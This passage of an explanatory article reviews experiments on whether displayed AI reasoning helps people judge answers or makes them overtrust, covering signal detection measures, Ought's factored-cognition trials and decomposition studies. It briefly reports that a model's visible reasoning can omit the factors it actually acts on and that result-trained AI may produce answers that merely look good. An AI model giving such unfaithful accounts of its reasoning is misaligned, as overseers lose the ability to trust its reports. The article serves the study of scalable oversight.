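# Does showing people an AI's step-by-step reasoning help them judge its answers, or make them trust it too much?

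## What is shown to the evaluator, and how good judgment is measured

Many AI systems show their users some working before the answer. These systems run on large language models, programs that generate text one small fragment (a token) at a time. The systems often restate the question, split it into smaller ones, solve those and combine the results. *Decomposed reasoning* is an answer shown with the smaller questions or steps behind it, each with its own result. The *evaluator* is the person who must decide whether to accept the answer.

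Researchers disagree about whether the steps help with that decision. Some expect the steps to expose errors that a bare answer would hide. Others expect them to persuade, because fluent steps make an answer look sound whether or not it is. A third view is that the effect depends on how much effort it takes the reader to check the steps. Experiments with human readers can distinguish between these views, provided it is clear what the readers saw and how the experimenters scored them. Both details need care because the word "reasoning" covers very different displays, and the most obvious score, the percentage of correct judgments, can rise while people accept more wrong answers.

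### Four displays of one answer

Suppose someone asks an AI how much the rice for ten people costs if a recipe for four uses 300 grams and rice costs €2.40 a kilogram. The question takes two steps: ten people need 750 grams, and 750 grams cost €1.80. Suppose the AI gets the first step wrong and answers €2.04. An evaluator could see that wrong answer in any of these forms.

| Display | What the evaluator reads |
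|---|---|
| Answer only | €2.04 |
| Chain of thought | Ten people are two and a half times as many as four, so they need 850 grams of rice. Rice costs €2.40 a kilogram, and 0.85 × 2.40 = 2.04. The rice costs €2.04. |
| Subquestion tree | What does the rice for ten people cost? €2.04.<br>– How much rice do ten people need? 850 grams.<br>– What do 850 grams cost at €2.40 a kilogram? €2.04. |
| Post-hoc explanation | €2.04 is correct. The amount of rice grows with the number of guests, and the price depends on the weight. A little over two euros is a reasonable price for ten portions. |

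With only the bare answer, the evaluator must do the whole calculation. A *chain of thought* is step-by-step reasoning, in continuous prose or a numbered list, that comes before the answer. Here it contains a false number, 850, which an evaluator who multiplies 300 by two and a half will catch. A *subquestion tree* splits a question into smaller questions, each with a subanswer, and combines the subanswers into the final answer. Here the same false number is the answer to its own subquestion, so the evaluator can check it without reading the rest. The second subanswer is correct given the first, so an evaluator who checks only the last step will find nothing wrong.

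The *post-hoc explanation* is a justification that the AI writes once the answer is fixed. In the table's example, only the first sentence is factually false. The example gives no intermediate results, so the evaluator has nothing to recalculate. A more detailed post-hoc explanation that listed the steps would look just like a chain of thought. Readers usually cannot tell from the text alone whether the model wrote an explanation before or after settling on the answer.

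A *reasoning trace* is the raw text that a reasoning model (a model trained to write out long working) produces before its answer. It can include false starts, repeated checks and abandoned approaches. A *summary* is a shorter text based on the trace, and it can leave out what an evaluator needs. For example, "Scaled the recipe to ten people, then applied the price per kilogram" would accurately summarize the working on the rice question but omit the 850.

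### Why models write steps, and who reads them

Developers make models break questions down because the answers get better. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, a model needs room for scratch work to correct itself before it answers. It can use that room to try an approach, check an intermediate result and give up on a path that fails. OpenAI's guide similarly says that the extra tokens are used for "breaking down the prompt" and considering several approaches. Splitting is particularly useful for broad questions, where it is unclear at first what information is missing, because each smaller question makes one missing piece explicit. *Researchy Questions* (Rosset, Chung and colleagues, 2024) collected about 100,000 such questions from the logs of a search engine and found that answering through subquestions had benefits over answering directly. The language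 model GPT-4 wrote an average of 14.3 subquestions per question, compared with 3.8 for questions from HotpotQA, an older test of factual questions that need two or more lookups. One question, about the economic benefits of public transport, became four main questions with eleven more beneath them. An evaluator checking a full answer with that structure would have much more than two lines to read.

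Developers introduced reasoning text to improve models' answers, but users now read it as an explanation. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) lists 25 methods for making models reason, from plain chains of thought to trees, graphs and reusable templates, and the criteria their inventors used to judge them. For nearly all of the methods, the criterion is accuracy on test questions. A method could do very well on that criterion and still produce text in which people struggle to find mistakes.

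A related worry is that the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. When Anthropic first made its models' thinking visible in 2025, it warned that models very often act on factors that the visible thinking leaves out. This matters less when an evaluator can check the steps themselves. For example, an evaluator can see that two and a half times 300 grams is not 850 grams without knowing how the model got that figure. It matters more when every displayed step is sound and the text omits the cause of the error, because even a careful reader will then find no mistake in the text. Lim and colleagues therefore distinguish the trace from what they call the representation, the form in which users see it, and study only whether the form helps people.

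### What products show in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold their models' raw reasoning. Anthropic's programming interface for developers has no setting that returns it. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but Anthropic omits it by default for its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The model may refuse if a user asks it to repeat its reasoning in the answer. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and provides summaries only to developers who ask for them. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which in September 2026 covered models up to Gemini 3.8, describes the same arrangement, with the final output provided by default and summaries on request.

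DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, takes a different approach. Its *Thinking Mode* is on by default, and the model outputs a chain of thought before the final answer. DeepSeek's sample code reads this text from a separate field alongside the answer, so a developer can display it without extra setup.

These guides describe what developers receive, but what a user sees depends on the application. According to Google Cloud's *Thinking*, Agent Studio, a tool for trying out prompts, shows summaries by default in a panel that the user can expand. Practice also changes within a single company. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that the coding tool Codex had stopped displaying summaries on 9 July 2026, although the programming interface still delivered them.

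Competition is a major reason for withholding reasoning traces. Anthropic showed Claude Sonnet 3.7's raw thinking in 2025 and moved to summaries with the next generation of models. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the company encrypts the reasoning to prevent distillation, the practice of training another model on a model's output without permission. That argument does not cover whether evaluators judge answers better with the full trace, a summary or nothing.

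Reasoning summaries differ in how much an evaluator can check. Anthropic's guide includes one for finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. It lists each division with its remainder, down to the result of 21, so a reader can confirm every line. OpenAI's guide includes a four-sentence summary for a question about the capital of France. Apart from naming Paris, it is mostly about how brief and charming the reply should be. The comparison is a little unfair, since a remembered fact has no steps to list, but we could learn little about one kind of summary from a study that used only the other.

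An evaluator who sees neither the trace nor a summary may still see an explanation, because the answer itself often contains one. In Anthropic's sample, the reply describes the method of repeated division, and in a Google Cloud sample, the reply solves a quadratic equation in three different ways. The model writes this explanation after its hidden reasoning, when it will usually have settled on an answer, so the explanation resembles a post-hoc one more than a chain of thought. Experiments with summaries and post-hoc explanations are therefore closer to what most users of the American products usually see than experiments with raw traces, which apply most directly to DeepSeek and to models that people run themselves.

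### The four outcomes

Whatever the display, the evaluator accepts or rejects an answer that is in fact right or wrong. This gives four possible outcomes.

| | The AI's answer is right | The AI's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator accepts | correct acceptance | overreliance |
| Evaluator rejects | underreliance | correct rejection |

Two numbers describe the whole table: the share of right answers that evaluators accept and the share of wrong answers that they accept. Good judgment means accepting most right answers and few wrong ones. A study has to report both numbers to measure this, because evaluators can avoid underreliance by accepting every answer, or avoid overreliance by rejecting every answer.

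Some experiments ask for more than a verdict. *Error localization* means naming the particular step that is wrong. It is a stricter test than rejection, because people can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. Someone who turns down €2.04 in the belief that rice costs more than €2.40 a kilogram has made a correct rejection and missed the error. A *false alarm* is a report of an error in an answer or step that is right. (Some psychology texts use the same term for accepting a wrong answer, which invites confusion when one compares studies.)

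### Discrimination and acceptance bias

When reasoning is added to an answer and people's verdicts change, two different things may have happened. They may have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is *discrimination*. Or they may have become readier to accept answers in general, right or wrong, which is *acceptance bias*. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew out of the problem of picking out a faint signal from noise, has a measure for each:

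d′ = z(acceptance rate for right answers) − z(acceptance rate for wrong answers)

c = −½ × [z(acceptance rate for right answers) + z(acceptance rate for wrong answers)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the horizontal axis of the standard bell curve, which peaks at zero and has a standard deviation of one. For example, z of 60% is 0.25, because 60% of the area under the curve lies to the left of that point. Similarly, z of 50% is 0, z of 40% is −0.25 and z of 80% is 0.84. The conversion stretches the scale near its ends, so going from 60% to 70% adds 0.27, while going from 89% to 99% adds 1.10. This is reasonable because the last few mistakes are usually the hardest to remove.

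The formulas are based on a simple model of how the evaluator judges answers. Each answer seems sound to the evaluator to some degree. These impressions form one bell curve for right answers and another, equally wide but somewhat lower on the scale, for wrong answers. The curves overlap, so some wrong answers seem sounder than some right ones. The evaluator sets a threshold and accepts every answer above it. The distance between the two peaks is d′, and the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them is c. A d′ of zero means that the evaluator cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at all. A c of zero means that the threshold is neutral, a negative c that it is lenient, and a positive c that it is strict.

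Showing people the reasoning can help them tell right answers from wrong ones, which moves the curves apart and raises d′. The same display can also make them more willing to accept an answer whether or not it is right, which lowers the threshold and makes c more negative.

### A worked example

In an invented example, people who see only an AI's answers accept 60% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. When they also see its reasoning, they accept 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones.

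| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 60% |
| d′ (discrimination) | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| c (acceptance bias) | 0.00 | −0.55 |
| Accuracy if 50% of answers are right | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy if 90% of answers are right | 60% | 76% |
| Accuracy if 10% of answers are right | 60% | 44% |

Seeing the reasoning barely changed these evaluators' discrimination, meaning their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Its effect was almost entirely to make them accept answers more often, as their acceptance bias shifted substantially from neutral to lenient.

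Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, hides this because it varies with the mix of right and wrong answers, even when evaluators behave identically. If half the answers are right, accuracy is 60% in both conditions, and someone looking only at accuracy would conclude that the reasoning had no effect. If 90% are right, accuracy rises from 60% to 76%, and the same reasoning seems to help a great deal. If only 10% are right, it seems to do serious harm.

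Among 1,000 answers of which 900 are right, people who don't see the AI's reasoning accept 540 right answers and 40 wrong ones. People who see it accept 720 right answers and 60 wrong ones. They accept 180 more right answers, but the number of wrong answers they accept also rises by 20, or half. Showing the reasoning does more good than harm if accepting a wrong answer does less than nine times as much damage as rejecting a right one. The damage is surely less than that for a film recommendation, but it could be far greater for a drug dose.

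Leniency is therefore not a fault in itself. Signal detection theory gives the threshold that keeps the expected damage lowest:

best c = (1 / d′) × ln[(share of wrong answers / share of right answers) × (damage from accepting a wrong answer / damage from rejecting a right one)]

If 90% of answers are right and accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, the best c for someone with a d′ of 0.51 is about −4.3. In practice this means accepting everything, which gives an accuracy of 90%, higher than either group in the table. If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, the best c is zero. So accepting more answers may be sensible where the AI is nearly always right and mistakes do little harm. It is dangerous where errors are common or serious, and above all where people accept more because of how the text reads but are no better at telling which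 answers are wrong.

The share of right answers also affects "false trust", which *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) defines as the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong. In the invented example, people accept 50% more wrong answers, but false trust rises only from 40% to 43% when half the answers are right, and from about 7% to 8% when nine in ten are right. The rise is small because people also accept more right answers, which increases the denominator. The measure is useful for judging how far one can rely on an evaluator's approval, but it does not show how often evaluators accept wrong answers.

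Experimenters often make about half the answers wrong, as Palod and colleagues did in their study of hard examination problems, so that they can detect overreliance. If the AI were nearly perfect, people who trusted it blindly would look like excellent judges. But the even split makes the experiment less realistic. People who use a system that is usually right have reason to accept its answers more readily, so the experiment's raw acceptance rates may not apply to them. Discrimination (d′) should carry over better, because in theory it does not depend on where people set their threshold for accepting an answer. However, people who expect few errors may also read less carefully, which would lower d′ as well.

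Small studies can detect a strong push towards acceptance but miss a modest gain in discrimination. In an experiment the size of Palod and colleagues', with 25 people per condition each judging eight answers, half of them wrong, each condition gives about 100 verdicts on right answers and 100 on wrong ones. At that size, the difference in d′ between the two columns of the table, 0.08, would have a standard error of roughly 0.26, even if all the verdicts are treated as independent, so it could not be distinguished from zero. The difference in c, 0.55, would have a standard error of about 0.13 and would be clearly detectable. "No significant improvement" in such a study is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning carried no information. Distinguishing a d′ difference of 0.08 from zero would take more than 4,000 verdicts of each kind in each condition.

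Scores for individual people are even less reliable. Someone who accepts all four right answers has an acceptance rate of 100%, which makes z infinite. To avoid this, researchers either pool the verdicts of many people or apply a small correction to the counts. Both methods are common, and both introduce some error.

### The answer-only baseline

Suppose a study reports only the right-hand column of the table, and people who saw the reasoning accepted 60% of wrong answers. We can't tell from this figure how the reasoning affected their judgment. They may trust AI in general, the questions may have been so hard that they had nothing else to go on, or the wrong answers may have been plausible. Without seeing the reasoning, they might still have accepted 60% of the wrong answers. Or they might have accepted 75%, in which case the reasoning helped.

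The effect of showing reasoning is measured against an *answer-only baseline*, a condition in which evaluators see the AI's answer without the reasoning. Both conditions must use the same questions and answers, and what each evaluator sees must be assigned at random. Otherwise, differences in the material or the people could explain the result. The effect of the reasoning is then the change between conditions in d′ (how well evaluators tell correct answers from incorrect ones) and in c (their overall tendency to accept or reject answers).

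Experiments that compare only different kinds of reasoning cannot show whether people judge answers better with reasoning than without it. If people catch more errors in a subquestion tree than in a chain of thought, the tree is the better display, but both may still be worse than a bare answer. Two displays that perform equally well may also both be much better than a bare answer.

The baseline also differs from a condition in which people answer the questions without any AI. Comparing against a no-AI condition shows whether the AI as a whole is useful to people, and a strong AI can be very useful to people who have no idea when it is wrong. The baseline isolates the effect of reasoning on an evaluator, but a bare "€2.04" is rarer in daily use than in the laboratory, because the replies of current products tend to contain some explanation even when the trace stays hidden. The baseline therefore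 does not reproduce the choice a company faces when it decides whether to add a summary to a reply that already contains an explanation.

### Why ratings are not enough

Many studies also ask people how much they trust the AI, how helpful they found the explanation or which display they prefer. These ratings are easy to collect and compare, and they matter to a company that wants people to use its product. But they do not measure judgment, because they do not take into account whether the answer was right. An average trust rating of six out of seven is appropriate for an AI that is right 95% of the time but far too high for one that is right half the time.

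Ratings can even favor displays that lead to worse judgments. An explanation that convinces someone of a wrong answer leaves them satisfied, so they rate it highly. A display that makes people stop at a doubtful step and recalculate may feel like hard work. In Lim and colleagues' comparison of six formats, people preferred plans and subproblems but found errors better in plain chains of thought. Palod and colleagues' participants rated raw traces the least helpful explanations and one-sided post-hoc explanations the most helpful, though verdicts were slightly more accurate with the traces. A developer who chose among displays by ratings alone could easily end up with the most persuasive one.

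Statements of confidence are more useful, as long as researchers compare them with how often people's verdicts are correct. If people say they are 80% sure of their verdicts and 80% of those verdicts are correct, their confidence is well calibrated. If seeing the AI's reasoning raises their confidence to 95% while the share of correct verdicts stays at 80%, the reasoning has made them overconfident. Like d′ and c, this comparison requires a record of whether each of the AI's answers was right.

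## The view that displayed steps expose errors

A person who cannot judge a whole answer may still be able to judge its parts. Few people can tell whether a long review of the evidence on iron supplements reached the right conclusion, but many more can tell whether one of the trials behind it was randomized, or whether the participants were like themselves. If the conclusion is wrong, at least one of the parts should be wrong too, and an evaluator who sees them has a chance of finding the error without redoing the work.

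The nonprofit research lab Ought developed this idea under the name *factored cognition*, meaning ways of breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains it with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question, which is enough time to look up facts and do some calculations but not to learn an unfamiliar field of physics. This person can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also get 15 minutes each but work so fast that their replies arrive immediately. Each copy can call on 100 more. Ought wanted to know which problems such a hierarchy could solve. The thought experiment follows a proposal by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model learns to imitate people doing small tasks and developers then apply the model repeatedly to do large ones.

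Displayed steps appeal to evaluators because they offer a reason for trust that does not depend on a track record. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them, although they had never watched a similar telescope unfold in space. Long-range forecasts and policy advice must also be judged without a track record, since their results arrive late or never. Ought also feared that an AI trained only to get good results would learn to produce results that merely look good, and hoped that people could prevent this by checking the role of each component.

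In Ought's *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on an online forum in August 2022, the lab showed how far a question might be split into smaller ones. "Was this a double-blind study?" becomes a question about the participants and one about the researchers. The question about the participants leads to whether there was a placebo, and then to which paragraphs mention placebos. The final question is whether a particular paragraph says there was a placebo, which almost anyone who can read the paragraph can answer.

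*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) still describes decomposition as a core strategy for scalable oversight, the effort to help people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. Its supporters accept that some subtasks will be hard. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that experts will still disagree about some of them, such as deciding how much weight an experiment deserves. On this account, decomposition still helps as long as people can judge each subtask more easily than the whole.

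OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compared training models with feedback on each step of a solution and training them with feedback on the final result alone. Feedback on each step led to significantly better performance, so judging individual steps can provide information that judging only the answer does not. This result does not settle whether seeing the steps helps readers judge answers.

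### The arithmetic of checking steps

Suppose an answer has n steps, and an evaluator checks each one and rejects the answer if any step seems wrong. Let q be the chance of spotting a wrong step and f the chance of a false alarm on a right one. Then:

chance of rejecting a right answer = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

chance of rejecting an answer with one wrong step = 1 − (1 − q) × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹

The evaluator accepts an answer, right or wrong, only if they pass all n steps, so they accept one with a single wrong step only if they miss that error and pass every other step.

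With eight steps, q = 80% and f = 3%, the evaluator rejects about 84% of wrong answers and 22% of right ones. About four of those 84 percentage points come from false alarms on other steps, where the evaluator rejects the answer without finding the error. The evaluator still judges answers well, with a d′ (the measure of discrimination) of about 1.8 and a nearly neutral threshold.

The figures change with the number of steps:

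| Steps | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 81% |
| 8 | 22% | 84% |
| 15 | 37% | 87% |
| 40 | 70% | 94% |

GPT-4 wrote 15 subquestions for the question about public transport. Going from two steps to 15 raises the share of wrong answers caught by six percentage points and the share of right answers lost by 31. The evaluator would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.6% per step to keep the share of right answers lost at 22% over 40 steps.

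False alarms matter most when the AI is usually right. If 900 of 1,000 eight-step answers are right, this evaluator rejects 84 wrong answers and 195 right ones, so about 70% of its rejections are mistakes. A defender of the view can fairly reply that a flag need not be a final verdict. The flag marks a particular step, and rechecking one step takes little work compared with redoing the whole answer.

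The calculation also shows that the condition in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* is slightly too weak. Checking steps helps only if they are easier to judge than the whole answer by a margin that grows with the number of steps. An evaluator with q = 80% and f = 3% has a d′ of 2.7 on single steps but only 1.8 on the eight-step answer, because the false alarms add up. Someone who could judge the whole answer directly with a d′ of 2 would do better to ignore the steps, even though each step is easier to judge.

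Having people check fewer steps could reduce the number of right answers they reject. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* describes systems in which a model handles the subtasks it is confident about and passes the rest to people. If a person checked only two of the eight steps, they would reject 6% of right answers instead of 22%. But they would miss any error in the other six, so the approach would depend on the model being unsure about the steps that contain errors.

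All these figures hold only if every wrong answer has a visibly wrong step. If half the wrong answers contain only steps that look sound, the evaluator rejects that half no more often than right answers, and the share of all wrong answers caught drops from 84% to 53%.

Someone must also check how the parts combine. An AI could correctly find the amount of rice ten people need (750 grams) and the price per kilogram, then add the two numbers. Each subanswer would pass, but the final answer would be wrong. Combining the parts is in effect one more step, with its own chances that a checker will catch an error or raise a false alarm.

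The formulas also treat the judgments of different steps as independent, which is doubtful when one person reads them all. A reader who has approved seven steps may skim the eighth, and one who already believes the conclusion may judge every step too leniently. Both habits lower q. Dependence can also reduce the number of right answers lost, if the same few suspicious readers raise most of the false alarms.

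### Ought's experiments with human judges

Ought tried to enforce independence by giving the steps to different people. According to its *What we do and why* (2019), the lab first asked participants to solve problems by splitting them up, then in March 2019 switched to splitting up the evaluation of finished answers. It switched partly because checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku, and partly because solving any problem of interest this way required an enormous tree of subtasks.

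In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers. One was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a plausible wrong answer. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions. Each question also got an honest and a malicious answer, and a new judge had to choose between them in the same way. The experts could argue as they liked but could not misquote the review.

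By October 2019, Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. One tree had 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 participants, and it was still unfinished after more than two months. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text, so Ought concluded that several people would have to do each subtask and vote.

The next experiment, Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), was simpler and produced quantitative results. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built the best case for the claim, supporting it with subclaims and supporting those with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the case. Each judge saw one step of the resulting argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Some judged whether a subclaim followed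 from its quotations, and others whether the main claim followed from the subclaims, so the experiment did test how the parts combine. A claim passed only if all its steps passed.

The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. People who saw only the claim gave a median estimate of 50% that it was true, for true and false claims alike. With the two-level trees, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. This was clearly better than judging from the claim alone, even though the participants had read almost none of the review.

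The method also rejected 14 true claims. The trees had 4.2 steps on average, so an acceptance rate of 42% corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 19% per step, roughly six times the rate in the worked example. The false-alarm rate was high partly because of how Ought combined the estimates. The judges disagreed widely, and the rule behind these figures rejected a step if roughly the most skeptical of its judges rated its probability below 23%.

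Ought chose that rule after seeing the data, and the result depends heavily on it. Under a more moderate rule, with the 25th percentile of the estimates and a threshold of 50%, accuracy fell from 69% to 59%, and about four in ten accepted claims were false. Two-level trees were not clearly better than one-level trees, which reached 65% under their own best rule. Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment wrote the claims and built the trees.

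Under the moderate rule, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges had failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese communism and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. None of them showed that the reviewer was pleased about the politics in particular, though together they seemed to support the claim. The reviewer had actually welcomed the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out the gap, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no quotation states what the evidence lacks.

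In 2022, Ought wrote that its findings "seemed brittle" and depended heavily on the choice of task. When an experiment failed, the researchers could not easily tell whether the cause was decomposition or an unsuitable task. By then the lab was building a research assistant, Elicit, on the same principles. The experiments suggest that people can sometimes judge a claim from its parts when they cannot judge it on its own, but that they make too many errors per step for this to work on longer arguments.

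### Subquestions and subanswers beside an AI's answer

Ought's participants judged arguments that people had written. Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) ran a more direct test with a language model in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*. They picked 100 HotpotQA questions that each required two lookups, choosing them so that the model, a small version of Google's T5, had answered exactly half correctly. One question asked how close to Louisville the actor Randal Malone was born. Participants saw the model's answer, "107 mi southwest", and could also see two subquestions with their subanswers: Malone was born in Owensboro, Kentucky, and Owensboro is 107 miles from Louisville.

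Fifty participants, recruited online, judged 20 questions in each of five conditions. Xie and colleagues rotated the conditions so that every question appeared in each of them, and nobody saw the same question twice. Three of the conditions included the model's answer:

| Shown with the question | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 58.2% | 83% | 67% |
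| Answer and subquestions | 56.6% | 79% | 66–68% |
| Answer, subquestions and subanswers | 63.5% | 82% | 53–55% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. Xie and colleagues report recall (here, the share of right answers that people accepted) and precision (the share of accepted answers that were right). With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the share of wrong answers accepted is recall × (1 − precision) / precision. For the full display, this is 82.1% × 39.2% / 60.8%, or 53%. Calculating it from accuracy instead gives 55%. The results probably differ because the published figures are averages over participants.

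Seeing the subanswers cut overreliance by 12 to 14 percentage points and left the acceptance of right answers almost unchanged. People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) rose from about 0.5 to about 0.8, and they became somewhat less inclined to accept answers overall. This fits the view that steps expose errors. If the steps merely persuaded people, overreliance should have risen. Showing the subquestions alone had no effect, so the benefit did not come from the appearance of careful analysis. The gain is modest, though, since people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

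The accuracy of the model's subanswers explains both the gain and its limits. Xie and colleagues checked the subanswers for all 676 questions in the set from which they drew the sample. When the main answer was right, 85% of the subanswers were right too, compared with 64% when it was wrong, so a wrong subanswer was a warning sign. But with two subquestions per question, those percentages mean that at least 17 of the 59 wrong main answers (29%) came with two right subanswers, and between 15% and 30% of the right main answers came with at least one wrong subanswer. Even someone who knew whether each subanswer was right, and rejected the main answer whenever one was wrong, would have missed those wrong answers and rejected those right ones.

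This happened because T5 produced the subanswers separately from its main answer. Another model had written the subquestions, and T5 answered each one on its own, as a test of what it knew. A reader could therefore notice when the subanswers disagreed with the main answer. In ordinary decomposed reasoning, a model writes its final answer with the earlier steps in its context, so the two will usually agree even when both are wrong, and readers lose one of the clues that Xie and colleagues' participants had. The other two conditions suggest that this clue mattered. People who saw the subquestions and subanswers without the main answer predicted whether the model would get the question right with only 53.1% accuracy. Adding the source text raised this to 57.0%, still below the 63.5% for people who could compare the subanswers with the main answer.

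The even split between right and wrong answers also makes the subanswers look more helpful than they would be on the full set, where T5 was wrong only about 9% of the time. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, their accuracy on the full set would be about 79% with or without the subanswers. With them, people would catch a few more wrong answers but also reject slightly more right ones.

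In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues tested whether the quality of the subquestions matters. The subquestions in the main study were unusually good, because their makers used hints to generate them and filtered out poor ones. Thirty new participants judged 60 of the questions with subquestions from three automatic systems. Accuracy was 58.3% with ModularQA, 57.7% with DecompRC and 53.1% with ONUS. The main change was that people accepted fewer right answers (69%, 65% and 54% respectively, compared with 82% in the main study). Clumsy subquestions seem to have made people suspicious of answers in general. People judged answers better with DecompRC's subquestions than with ONUS's, yet when another group ranked the systems for wording, relevance and informativeness, DecompRC came last on all three.

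Those comparisons are only rough. The 82% comes from the main study, which had different participants and 40 more questions, and the second experiment had no answer-only baseline. Still, none of the automatic systems did noticeably better than the 58.2% that people in the main study reached when they saw only the answer.

The study is dated, since its version of T5 had 220 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A current model would write far better subquestions than any of the three systems and make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but readers might not spot the remaining mistakes as easily as T5's. No one seems to have repeated the study with a current model. The nearest recent experiment, by Palod and colleagues, compared bare answers with traces, summaries and explanations, but not with subquestions.

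### Fact-checking briefs

Questions and answers can also help people judge claims that don't come from an AI. In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020) gave people short question-and-answer briefs, called QABriefs, to read before they checked a public claim. The brief for the claim that Social Security was basically invented at the University of Wisconsin–Madison contained three questions: what social security is, when Franklin Roosevelt introduced it and who invented it. Each question was followed by a passage from the web that answered it.

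Crowdworkers judged 500 claims as true, false or in between, using a search bar and, in some conditions, a brief. Professional fact-checkers' verdicts served as the standard. QABriefs raised the crowdworkers' accuracy by 10% compared with the search bar alone, and briefs of any kind cut the average time from 8.8 minutes to around seven. A single relevant passage from Wikipedia did not improve accuracy, so extra reading alone was not enough. In a smaller study of 100 claims, graduate student volunteers improved their accuracy by only 4% and finished about 20% faster. They were more accurate than the crowdworkers to begin with and spent about twice as long on each claim, so a brief had less to add.

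Results were most accurate with briefs that people had written. These writers had read a professional's article about the claim before choosing the questions, so they knew which facts had decided the matter, an advantage that an AI's user would not have. Briefs from Fan and colleagues' automatic system also helped, but less.

The readers still had to combine the answers themselves, which could be difficult. One brief concerned the claim that higher courts overturn close to 80% of rulings by the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court. One answer gave a median reversal rate of around 70% for all federal circuits. Another gave the Ninth Circuit's rate as 2.5 cases per thousand. The first figure is presumably a share of the cases that the Supreme Court reviewed, and the second a share of all the cases that the circuit decided. A reader who checked each answer separately would find no error but could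 still draw the wrong conclusion.

Some crowdworkers also seemed to rely on the briefs too much. About 45% of those who received a human-written brief never used the search bar, although people who skipped it were less accurate. The brief saved time partly by replacing useful checking. The published results do not separate true claims from false ones, so they cannot show whether the briefs helped people tell the two apart or changed how readily they believed a claim. The study also compared the briefs with a search bar instead of an AI's bare verdict, so the gain reflects both the information in the briefs and their question-and-answer form.

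*CANDY* (2025), a more recent study of fact-checking, also does not isolate the effect of splitting a claim into questions, because it compared people with and without a language model's help. It found that this help raised people's accuracy on Chinese misinformation at every level of education from elementary school to a master's degree. However, each figure rests on about three people, since the 12 people at each level were divided among four conditions.

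### Programs split into subtasks

The largest gains in this line of research come from programming. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, asked 30 programmers to repair programs that GPT-4 had written for difficult contest problems. In one condition they got the original program, and in another they got a version that a model had reorganized into smaller functions, each with a described subtask. The researchers ran both versions on test cases to confirm that their output matched, so the reorganization could not itself fix the program. This isolates the effect of the layout better than any of the earlier experiments did.

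With the original programs, the 11 experts fully repaired 56.7% and the 19 less skilled programmers 30%. With the split programs, the figures were 90% and 63.3%, so the less skilled group slightly outperformed experts with the original programs. They also worked 3.3 times as fast, measured by the time to reach a given level of quality. Splitting hardly helped on easy problems, which fits the idea that it helps when the whole program is too hard to take in.

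The programmers' working records show how the split helped. In one program, it put two special cases, piles of size zero and equal piles, into functions of their own. Seeing them side by side, people quickly realized that a third special case was missing, which is the kind of error that Ought's judges overlooked. Splits chosen by a model that had learned from earlier repairs helped more than splitting the program mechanically at every loop and condition. People could not tell by looking which of two splits would help more. Their preferences matched the actual benefit 49.5% of the time, about what chance would produce.

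Repairing a program differs from deciding whether to accept an answer. The researchers had removed every program that already worked and asked participants to debug the rest, so no one needed persuading to distrust GPT-4's programs. Without working programs, the experiment also could not measure false alarms on correct ones. Wen and colleagues note that they did not test misleading programs, whose errors are subtle enough to overlook.

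## The view that displayed reasoning persuades more than it informs

The programmers in the last experiment knew that every program they received was broken. Someone who asks an AI a question has no such warning and reads the reasoning while deciding whether to believe the answer. Researchers who expect displayed reasoning to persuade think this reader probably won't check the steps, and will instead take fluent, detailed and orderly text as a sign of competence and accept the answer.

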